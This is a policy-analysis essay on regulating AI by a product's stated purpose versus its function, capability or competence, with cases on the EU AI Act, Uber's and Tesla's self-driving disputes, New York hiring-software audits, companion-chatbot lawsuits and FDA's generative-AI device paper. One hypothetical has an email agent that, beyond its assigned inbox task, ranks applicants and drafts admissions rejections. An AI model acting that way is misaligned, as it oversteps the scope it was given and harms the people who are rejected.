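The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as a single system if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A provider can't divide an asylum assessment among five modules and claim that each performs only a narrow procedural task. The same applies to agents that coordinate, if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

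The word "intended" leaves a difficult case unresolved. Suppose a college asks an office agent to clear its admissions inbox. The agent's provider sells it for email and scheduling, and all the provider's documents exclude its use for admissions decisions. The agent files the letters, finds more applicants than places, and drafts rejections for those with the weakest grades. A busy administrator sends the rejections.

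Under the draft, the agent would probably not be high-risk, even though Annex III covers systems for deciding who gets into a college and this agent has in effect helped to decide. The provider excluded that use, and the college asked only for help with its email. It would be odd to call that request misuse, since the provider sells the agent to handle email. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it would not support an authority's argument that the provider should have foreseen the problem.

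Timing also makes classification difficult, because a provider has to do it before putting its system on the market, but a customer can connect an agent to new databases and tools long afterwards. The agent may then affect decisions about loans or college places for the first time, even though the provider has changed nothing. If the customer combines agents from three companies, it is also unclear whether the customer or one of those companies is the provider of the combined system. Under Article 25, it is probably the customer, provided that connecting the agents counts as changing their purpose.

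A provider could reduce the problem by making the agent stop before it ranks or rejects applicants, which would protect them better than another line in the terms of service. Paragraph 12 doesn't require this because it concerns how the provider describes the system.

### The delayed duties and the power to extend Annex III

None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The 2026 amendments delayed them by sixteen months for Annex III uses, to December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to August 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that a standard on quality management appeared in October 2026 and that the others are still in development.

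Systems already on the market may remain exempt for longer. The European Commission explains that the Act applies to high-risk systems sold before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines still give that date as 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III uses. For chatbots, much will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. It seems to, since a new model can alter nearly everything the chatbot does, but a provider could argue that it has only improved one component. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

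The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, without a new law, and must review the list every year. It can also remove uses or change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exception. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. Health advice to the public is not one of those areas. The Commission could try to treat it as access to an essential service, but that seems a poor fit for a chatbot that people consult at home, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to cover it.

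Extending the list in Annex III would not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. Nearly all the entries cover systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose, and a new entry would presumably do the same. If the Commission added debt advice, for example, a provider could exclude that use and keep selling the same chatbot, as long as its advertising did not contradict the exclusion.

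## Disputes over self-driving cars, hiring software and companion chatbots

Whether a system falls under the EU's list of high-risk uses depends on what its provider intends it for. California's law on self-driving cars, at least on paper, instead covers technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle" without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber and Tesla both argued under that law that their cars only assisted a human driver. Uber's argument failed after a week, but Tesla's has kept its customers' cars outside the permit rules for years.

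### Uber's week in San Francisco

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads. Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) reproduces a letter in which Brian Soublet, the DMV's chief counsel, explained why. Permit holders must show that they can pay for damage, train their test drivers, and report collisions and any time someone had to disengage the technology for safety. The law exempts systems that only help a driver, such as collision avoidance.

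On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering passengers in San Francisco rides in Volvos fitted with its self-driving technology, each with an operator behind the wheel. Twenty companies had permits to test self-driving cars by then, but Uber did not. Brian Soublet of the California Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to stop that same day.

Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's programme, refused. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he compared the cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit. He said Uber's cars worked the same way because they could not drive without someone monitoring them, and the statute exempts technology that needs monitoring. He also said Uber had asked the DMV what was different about its technology and had received no answer. Uber described the cars as "self-driving, but not autonomous", according to Transport Topics'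 *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, called Uber's argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in Robohub's *Uber must follow California’s laws* (2016). Companies test a car because it can't yet drive reliably by itself, so under Uber's interpretation the testing rules would cover no test vehicles. The statute itself requires a person to monitor the cars being tested. Smith concluded that lawmakers meant the rules to cover cars that developers aim to automate.

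He accepted that Uber and Tesla both relied on a human to supervise and both collected data to build something more automated. But Uber called its cars self-driving and Tesla did not, and Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla's customers mainly wanted to get somewhere. The first difference was already shaky, since Tesla had begun using the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" that year. The second is more convincing, but it requires a judgement about why a car is on the road, even though the statute was written around what a car can do.

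Uber lost before any court ruled on its comparison. On 16 December, Neri and Tigno (2016), two lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. KQED reports that criticism grew after a video showed one of the Volvos going through a red light. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars and Uber withdrew them. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that the DMV's formal reason was that the cars "were not properly marked as test vehicles", but the DMV's statement, quoted by McGee, also repeated its position that they were autonomous vehicles. By March 2017 Uber had agreed to apply for a permit, according to Fortune (2017).

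### What Tesla told the state

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, the system takes over the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a draft of revised rules, treated only vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous.

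Tesla started testing a "Full Self-Driving" feature for city streets with selected drivers in 2020. In a November letter to the DMV, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla said the software could not recognise or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December it wrote that even the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". Meanwhile, customers were paying $10,000 for the package, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors that the technology would turn Teslas into robotaxis.

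Records released by the California DMV (2021) show that Tesla classified its own system and the state checked that classification through occasional phone calls. On a call in March 2021, officials asked about Elon Musk's prediction of Level 5, full automation in all conditions, by the end of the year. A Tesla engineer replied that it did not match "engineering reality". He said the cars would have to drive something like one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach the higher levels. Tesla described the system as firmly in Level 2 and said it would know well before a release if that was about to change. The DMV recorded this in a follow-up letter, along with Tesla's promise to seek a permit for anything at Level 3 or above.

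By Smith's reasoning, the pilot looked a lot like testing. It had 824 cars, most driven by employees, and Tesla tracked what its engineer called "disengagements" and used video of them to improve the software. Tesla was about to double the number of participants but was still making the video that would explain the system's limits to the new ones. Uber, by contrast, had put trained operators in its cars. Smith thought the law required the DMV to ask whether Tesla aspired to automation, but the correspondence is mostly about what the current version could do.

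Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* defended Tesla against the charge of contradicting itself, on the grounds that Tesla could honestly tell the state that its current feature was driver assistance and tell customers that a later one would drive the car. That is a fair reading of the letters, but it doesn't excuse the name "Full Self-Driving", which customers saw when the later feature did not exist.

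### The case over the names

The DMV eventually challenged Tesla's advertising instead of its classification. It accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

In 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). At a hearing in June 2024, it argued that "capability" meant an ability the cars would gain through future software updates. That would be a strange meaning for a buyer to infer, since people don't usually call something capable because of what it will be able to do later. Claims Journal (2024)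 reports that the judge sided with the DMV.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* (2026). On 16 December, the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

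Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that no suspension would follow. Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the decision against it. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) reports that the company wants the right to use the old names again, and says nobody could buy the features without seeing repeated statements that they don't make the car autonomous. Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved that anyone was confused. Electrek points out that roughly a third of buyers in a poll Tesla commissioned for the case were at least partly confused by the names. The suit appears to be undecided.

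In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing customers who had sued separately to bring class actions in California, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The same month, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that Tesla changed little else on its German web page and still promised that the car would drive people "almost anywhere" under supervision.

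In the California case, the DMV never treated Tesla's advertising as evidence that its cars were autonomous vehicles, and it could hardly have done so while accusing the company of false advertising. Under medical law, a seller who calls honey a cure has sold a drug, even though the honey cures nothing, whereas a carmaker that calls driver assistance self-driving has still sold only driver assistance. Tesla therefore had less reason than a health company to be modest in its marketing, because an exaggerated claim could bring a penalty for advertising but could not make its cars subject to the permit rules.

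### Better driving in the same category

Tesla's system has since improved a great deal. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on it about 95% of the time. He uses it even around construction work, which the 2020 version could not handle. A camera monitors him, whereas earlier versions required drivers to touch the wheel. His car is still Level 2, and he remains responsible for everything it does.

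A car's automation level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, and the manufacturer assigns that responsibility. A manufacturer can therefore keep improving its software and remain at Level 2 as long as it tells the driver to pay attention. The statute refers to capability, but in practice the manufacturer's instructions determine the category, much as a stated purpose does for medical software.

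Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers without supervision in parts of other American cities, but in the Bay Area every car has a safety driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the California DMV the data it requires above Level 2, though Tesla may also have technical reasons. California does require more of companies above that level. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a driverless permit for an ordinary car, and must report crashes, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

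Tesla still faces some oversight if it keeps its system at Level 2. In October 2025, federal regulators began investigating 2.88 million Teslas after linking the system to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Regulators can order a recall whatever level the maker has chosen, though usually only after people are already driving the cars.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

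The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, women's impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a tool with a poor one, though the employer could face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The law covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules, which apply it only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached by other means.

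Suppose a company scores applicants with software and also considers an interview and a work sample.

| Weight of software | Weight of interview | Weight of work sample | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 33% | 33% | 34% | No |
| "We look at everything" | "We look at everything" | "We look at everything" | It depends on what the employer concludes |

Most employers are probably in the last row, because few recruiters assign percentages to their impressions. Two companies could use the same program in the same way, but one could conclude that it drives hiring decisions and the other that it only informs them. Only the first would need an audit. Applicants can't check either conclusion, and the city can do so only by investigating inside the company.

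In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one that has placed itself outside the law's scope. The study therefore gives no rate of violation, but it shows that the law had produced very little public information about hiring software, even though producing such information was one of its purposes.

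In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years, and that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant who has received no notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

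Lawyers have also disputed what hiring software resembles. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a rejected applicant sued the company that supplied the software instead of the employers that used it. Workday argued that it only provided a tool. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software allegedly helped decide whom to reject. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only applies a filter that someone else has chosen. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies similarly depends on how much the employer relied on the software, which the employer usually judges for itself.

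Language models make that answer less reliable. Software that once scored each applicant can now write a page on their strengths and weaknesses. An employer could say that the page is reading material and not a "simplified output", although a page that ends by advising against an interview is surely a recommendation. Recruiters who find the summaries accurate may also stop reading the applications, just as doctors may stop checking notes that TORTUS drafts. The software then has more influence, but nothing obvious prompts the employer to reconsider its view that a person makes the decision.

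### Whether a companion chatbot is a product or speech

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app was a defective product and that its chatbots had presented themselves to her son as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

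Florida law, like that of other states, makes companies liable for defective products, but courts have generally refused to treat ideas, such as those in a novel, as products. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech, and compared the chatbots with characters in video games and films. Courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed songs and games for suicides. Garcia emphasised the chatbots' design, including the lack of effective age checks.

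Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The company had listed protected media that the app resembled, but she wanted to know in what relevant way it resembled them and why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

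Her distinction between design and ideas may be hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the design, but a chatbot's habit of declaring love is arguably both design and ideas, because the company's training produces the habit and it appears as words in a conversation. A novelist decides what a character will say to every reader, whereas Character Technologies can't know in advance what its chatbot will tell a particular child. That difference weakens the comparison with a novel, but the chatbot's words are no less like speech to the person reading them.

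No court resolved this in Garcia's case. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The May 2025 ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, so other courts may cite it but don't have to follow it.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026 under state consumer protection and privacy laws. He accused the company of presenting its app as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. Because he claims the company misled the public, the court has less need to decide whether a chatbot is a product, just as the DMV's advertising case didn't depend on whether a Tesla is an autonomous vehicle. This approach reduces the First Amendment problem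 but doesn't remove it, since the company can still argue that the state is punishing it for what the chatbots wrote.

### Companionship and therapy in state law

Several states passed laws in 2025 that treat companionship and therapy separately.

| State | What brings a chatbot under the law | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | It can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | The operator needs a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors to take breaks |
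| Utah (HB 452) | Its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy, or a reasonable person would believe it can | The supplier must disclose that it is AI, and faces limits on advertising and on selling users' data |
| Nevada (AB 406) | Its provider claims that it can provide mental health care | The provider may not make that claim |
| Illinois (HB 1806) | Someone uses it to provide or offer therapy | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it for them |

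California accepts that people will form attachments to chatbots and tries to make them safer, while Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people. A provider therefore has good reason to call its chatbot a friend to avoid the Illinois law, but doing so brings other duties in California. The Illinois law also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the label "self-help" may help providers avoid that law, much as "wellness" helps wristband makers avoid medical-device rules.

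A conversation within one app can move from friendship towards therapy, as when a teenager tells a companion chatbot that he can't sleep, and then that he sees no point in getting up. If the chatbot answers with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, it is doing some of what a therapist does, whatever its maker calls it. Utah's test seems best suited to this case because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe as well as on what the supplier claims. A disclaimer would help the supplier less in Utah than in Nevada.

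People can also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, alleged that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. California's definition of a companion chatbot could cover such a product because it refers to what a chatbot can do. But the law exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, so someone still has to decide what a chatbot is for.

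### What the fields share with medical software

In cars and hiring, as in medicine, companies usually get their systems placed in a lighter regulatory category by pointing to a person who remains in charge. Uber pointed to its operators, and Tesla points to its drivers. Employers say a recruiter makes the decision, and makers of clinical decision support rely on a doctor who can check the advice. Companion chatbots have no such person, because the user is the one at risk. If the safeguard is a message saying that the characters are invented, the supervising is left to that user, who may be a lonely 14-year-old.

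The legal effect of a company's claims about its product differs by field. A claim to treat disease can turn a product into a medical device, and a claim to provide therapy can bring a chatbot under Utah's law. Tesla's claims led to an advertising case but did not change its cars' Level 2 classification. In New York, whether hiring software is covered depends on the employer's own description of how its recruiters think, which it does not have to make public.

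Mistakes are also easier to see in some fields than in others. Anyone on the pavement can film a car running a red light, and California took Uber's cars off the road within days. A wrongly rejected job applicant sees only a polite email, and a doctor may blame a missed diagnosis on the disease. Companion chatbots leave a full transcript, but in Garcia's case the family read it only after her son's death.

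## Classifying by function, capability or competence instead of stated purpose

In most of these disputes, the company's description of its product strongly influenced the legal category. A rule could instead depend on what people use the product for, what the underlying model can do, or how well the finished product performs in tests. Someone then has to measure these things, and each kind of rule misses some risky systems.

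| | Function or foreseeable use | Capability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | What the product does when people ask, or what they will predictably ask of it | What the model can do, usually estimated from the computation used to train it | How well the finished product performs |
| Who measures it | The company, from its records, or outside testers | The developer that trained the model | The maker, with independent clinicians judging the answers |
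| What it catches | A writing assistant that thousands of people use to interpret blood tests | Very large general models, whatever their sellers call them | A medical product that does its job badly |
| What it misses | Dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet | Narrow models, and models that gain abilities cheaply | Products that never enter the medical rules |

### Function and foreseeable use

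Some laws already take into account more than a system's stated purpose. Utah's law on therapy chatbots uses a test based on what a reasonable person would believe, and the EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images covers systems that foreseeably produce them. The European Commission's draft presumption for broadly marketed systems also uses foreseeability, but only to interpret what the provider has told people. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, would go further. He told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health.

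An official can test a product's function before launch by giving it blood test results and seeing whether it interprets them. Nearly every general chatbot would try, so this test, like a rule based on ability, would cover too many products. A rule based on actual use would cover fewer, but the evidence appears only after launch and is mostly in the company's own records. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer may have no records of how they use it.

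Lawmakers would also have to decide how much medical use should trigger the rule. Suppose it applied once 5% of a product's conversations were medical. The imaginary writing assistant described earlier went from 20,000 medical conversations out of a million a day to 60,000 after its first upgrade, so the upgrade would raise its share from 2% to 6% and bring it under the rule. But a service with a billion conversations a day could handle ten million medical ones and remain exempt, because they would be only 1% of the total. A threshold based on the number of medical conversations would cover that service but miss a small app whose few hundred users all rely on it for diagnosis. Under either method, the company would probably be the first to decide which conversations count as medical, including ambiguous ones that start with a question like "Why am I so tired?"

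### Training computation as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can list everything a general model can do, so lawmakers have treated the amount of computation used to train it as a stand-in for its capabilities. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce dangers such as making biological weapons easier to develop. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies have further duties.

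A developer knows this number before release and can't change it by rewriting its advertising. But the number doesn't show how a model is used, so a court's visitor chatbot and a judge's assistant fall on the same side of the threshold if both run on the same model.

Developers can also add ability without much more training. The orchestrator in Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, contributes to its diagnostic skill but adds little or nothing to the computation used to train the underlying model. Better training methods also let later models match older ones with less computation. A computation threshold that suits one year's models may therefore miss equally capable ones a few years later.

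### A biology model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of AI models for studying and designing proteins. A researcher supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model predicts the rest. This could help with vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should require ESM3's provider to manage that risk. They conclude that the AI Act doesn't currently do so.

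They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and did not test them. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world danger, and an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. ESM3 is therefore more useful as a test of what the rule covers than as proof of a serious threat.

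A model can count as a systemic risk under the Act only if it is a general-purpose model, meaning that it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. By the rough test in the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among their examples of models that are not general-purpose.

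Even if ESM3 passed that test, it would fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Qureshi and colleagues give its training computation as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, about a ninth of 10²⁵. They attribute this figure to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and which anyone can download. That is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit of training data. With the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives:

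- smallest model: 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹
- largest model: 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10²³

The published figure fits the largest model much better, especially if training went through the data more than once. To match it, training the smallest model would have taken about 165 passes through the data, so that model probably falls below even the 10²³ mark. This makes the gap in the law wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because the larger models are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

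The Act is less restrictive than the guidelines. One of its recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the criteria for designation mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to use this power and revise its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, or adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

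Whether ESM3 generates "language" depends partly on an analogy. The title of the paper that introduced it calls it a language model, because it processes strings of amino acids much as a chatbot processes words. But the Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them an unusually wide range of abilities. Generating protein sequences does not obviously give a model that range. Calling ESM3 general because it can do many things with proteins is also a stretch, since a chess program would then be general because it can do many things with chess. An amendment would take longer, but it would let the EU regulate a narrow model because it is dangerous, without calling it general.

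### The FDA's table of independence and harm

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document proposes no policy and does not address whether FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

FDA's discussion paper covers only software functions that already count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it doesn't help developers determine whether their product is a device. A company that uses a disclaimer to keep its chatbot outside the device rules would never have to take FDA's tests. At least in this version, testing competence would therefore add to classification by stated purpose, and would not close the gap between stated and actual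 uses.

It isn't always clear even which products use generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device, but FDA had already cleared UpDoc's insulin app. Perhaps FDA doesn't count the app because its language model doesn't calculate the dose.

FDA suggests placing each function in a table with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and the other how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

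- giving information without directing action, such as a risk score for future heart problems
- giving information that directs action, such as strongly urging someone to seek emergency care
- taking action under a health professional's supervision
- taking action autonomously

More independent software isn't always riskier overall. The FDA considers it less risky for software to prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low risk, but advice on whether to go to the hospital with chest pain ranks as high risk, though both only provide information.

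FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's answer is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct action without words like "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. This approach is much stricter than the rules for deciding whether a product is a device, under which a maker's careful phrasing can still help keep the product from being classified as one.

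### An insulin program before and after it can act

Suppose a company sells a program that uses a language model to help adults with diabetes set the background dose on their insulin pumps. The company then releases an update that lets the program control the pumps.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does | Tells the patient to raise the dose | Raises the dose itself |
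| Position on the first axis | Information that directs action | Fully autonomous action |
| Harm if the dose is far too high | Severe: dangerously low blood sugar | Severe: dangerously low blood sugar |
| Who or what can stop a mistake | The patient, before changing the pump | Any limits built into the pump |
| Stated purpose | Managing insulin for adults with diabetes | Managing insulin for adults with diabetes |

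The update moves the program two places along the first axis but does not move it on the second, because the wrong dose does the same harm whoever enters it. A version in which a nurse approved each change would fall between the original and updated versions on the first axis. The broad statement of purpose could stay the same word for word, so the change in risk would appear in the table but not in the statement.

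Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares FDA's table with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. But independence is only a rough guide to likelihood, because it shows how easily a mistake can get past people, not how often the program makes one. A program that controls a pump well could harm fewer patients than one that gives bad advice to people who always follow it, so FDA would still need to test how well each program performs.

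### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

FDA's idea is to test the finished product in two stages. In the first, called benchmarking, the maker would run it through many standard tests. Innolitics lists ten areas these could cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Refusing too many reasonable requests would also count as a failure. The maker would set the pass marks in advance. Experts or a language model could judge the answers, provided they were independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

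The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the product under real or realistic conditions. A hospital could run the insulin program on current patients without showing anyone its advice, then have specialists compare that advice with what the staff did. Actors could also play patients with diabetes. FDA would not require every product to have a prospective clinical study, which follows patients from the start.

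The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the tests would cover the product as people will use it, because the instructions, safeguards and interface around a model all affect its answers. A maker therefore couldn't rely on exam results for the model alone. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential files on matters such as its training data and known weaknesses. The files would help small companies that build on models they can't inspect, but a developer that sells its model to thousands of other businesses may see little reason to take part.

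Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the FDA might compare a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician". A program could beat physicians and still be wrong more often than right, as one that scored 40% on Microsoft's hard cases would have done. The FDA also asks whether to compare a product with the care a patient would get without it. By that standard, a mediocre program could help someone facing a six-month wait for a specialist but harm someone with an appointment tomorrow.

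### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Suppose the insulin program has 10,000 conversations a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious mistakes is below one in 1,000, the maker would need about 3,000 test cases with none. The program would probably make about six such mistakes in those cases, so the maker would discover the problem before selling the program.

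If the FDA let the maker skip most of that testing and clinicians reviewed 300 conversations a week after launch, they would need to read 500 on average to find the first serious mistake, which would take them into the second week. By then the program would have had about 117,000 conversations and made more than 200 serious mistakes. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers recognise every mistake and that the maker acts after the first one they find.

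Monitoring after launch can find problems that no earlier test could, such as a supplier replacing the model in March after the maker tested it in January. Since 2024, Innolitics' founder has argued for less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward, partly because expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. His consultancy sells help with this kind of testing and monitoring, but he is right that a study done before launch measures only one version. The trade looks reasonable for advice about poison ivy but much less reasonable for a program that controls an insulin pump.

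The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

### Testing the comparison with a doctor

In a press release, FDA describes the approach as inspired "at a high level" by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The reasoning is that no exam covers every patient a doctor might meet, yet states license doctors who have passed exams and practised under supervision. Nobody can test a product on every question a patient might type either, so FDA could authorise one that has passed similar stages. The analogy depends on the claim that good performance on a sample predicts good performance elsewhere.

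| Feature | Doctor | AI product | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cases | Too many to examine | Too many to test | Yes |
| Passing an exam | Usually reflects years of wider training | May reflect test questions in the training data | Partly |
| Supervised practice | Takes years, with one patient at a time | A hospital can run the product silently on thousands of cases | Yes, and software may be easier to supervise |
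| Scope of approval | Medicine in general | The maker's stated purpose | No |
| Change over time | The same person comes to work next year | A supplier can replace the model overnight | No |
| Reach of a mistake | One doctor's patients | Possibly every user | No |
| Consequences of bad work | The doctor can lose a licence and an income | Only the maker can suffer a penalty | Only through the maker |

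Exams work for doctors partly because people who have one ability usually have related ones. Someone who can manage a rare drug interaction can nearly always convert grams to milligrams. It is riskier to assume this of a language model. GPT-4 and Llama-3, for example, stayed within their instructions on preventive care but often broke them in emergencies. More varied tests would help, as long as the developer can't train the model on them. The FDA therefore asks whether outside organisations could keep some test data secret.

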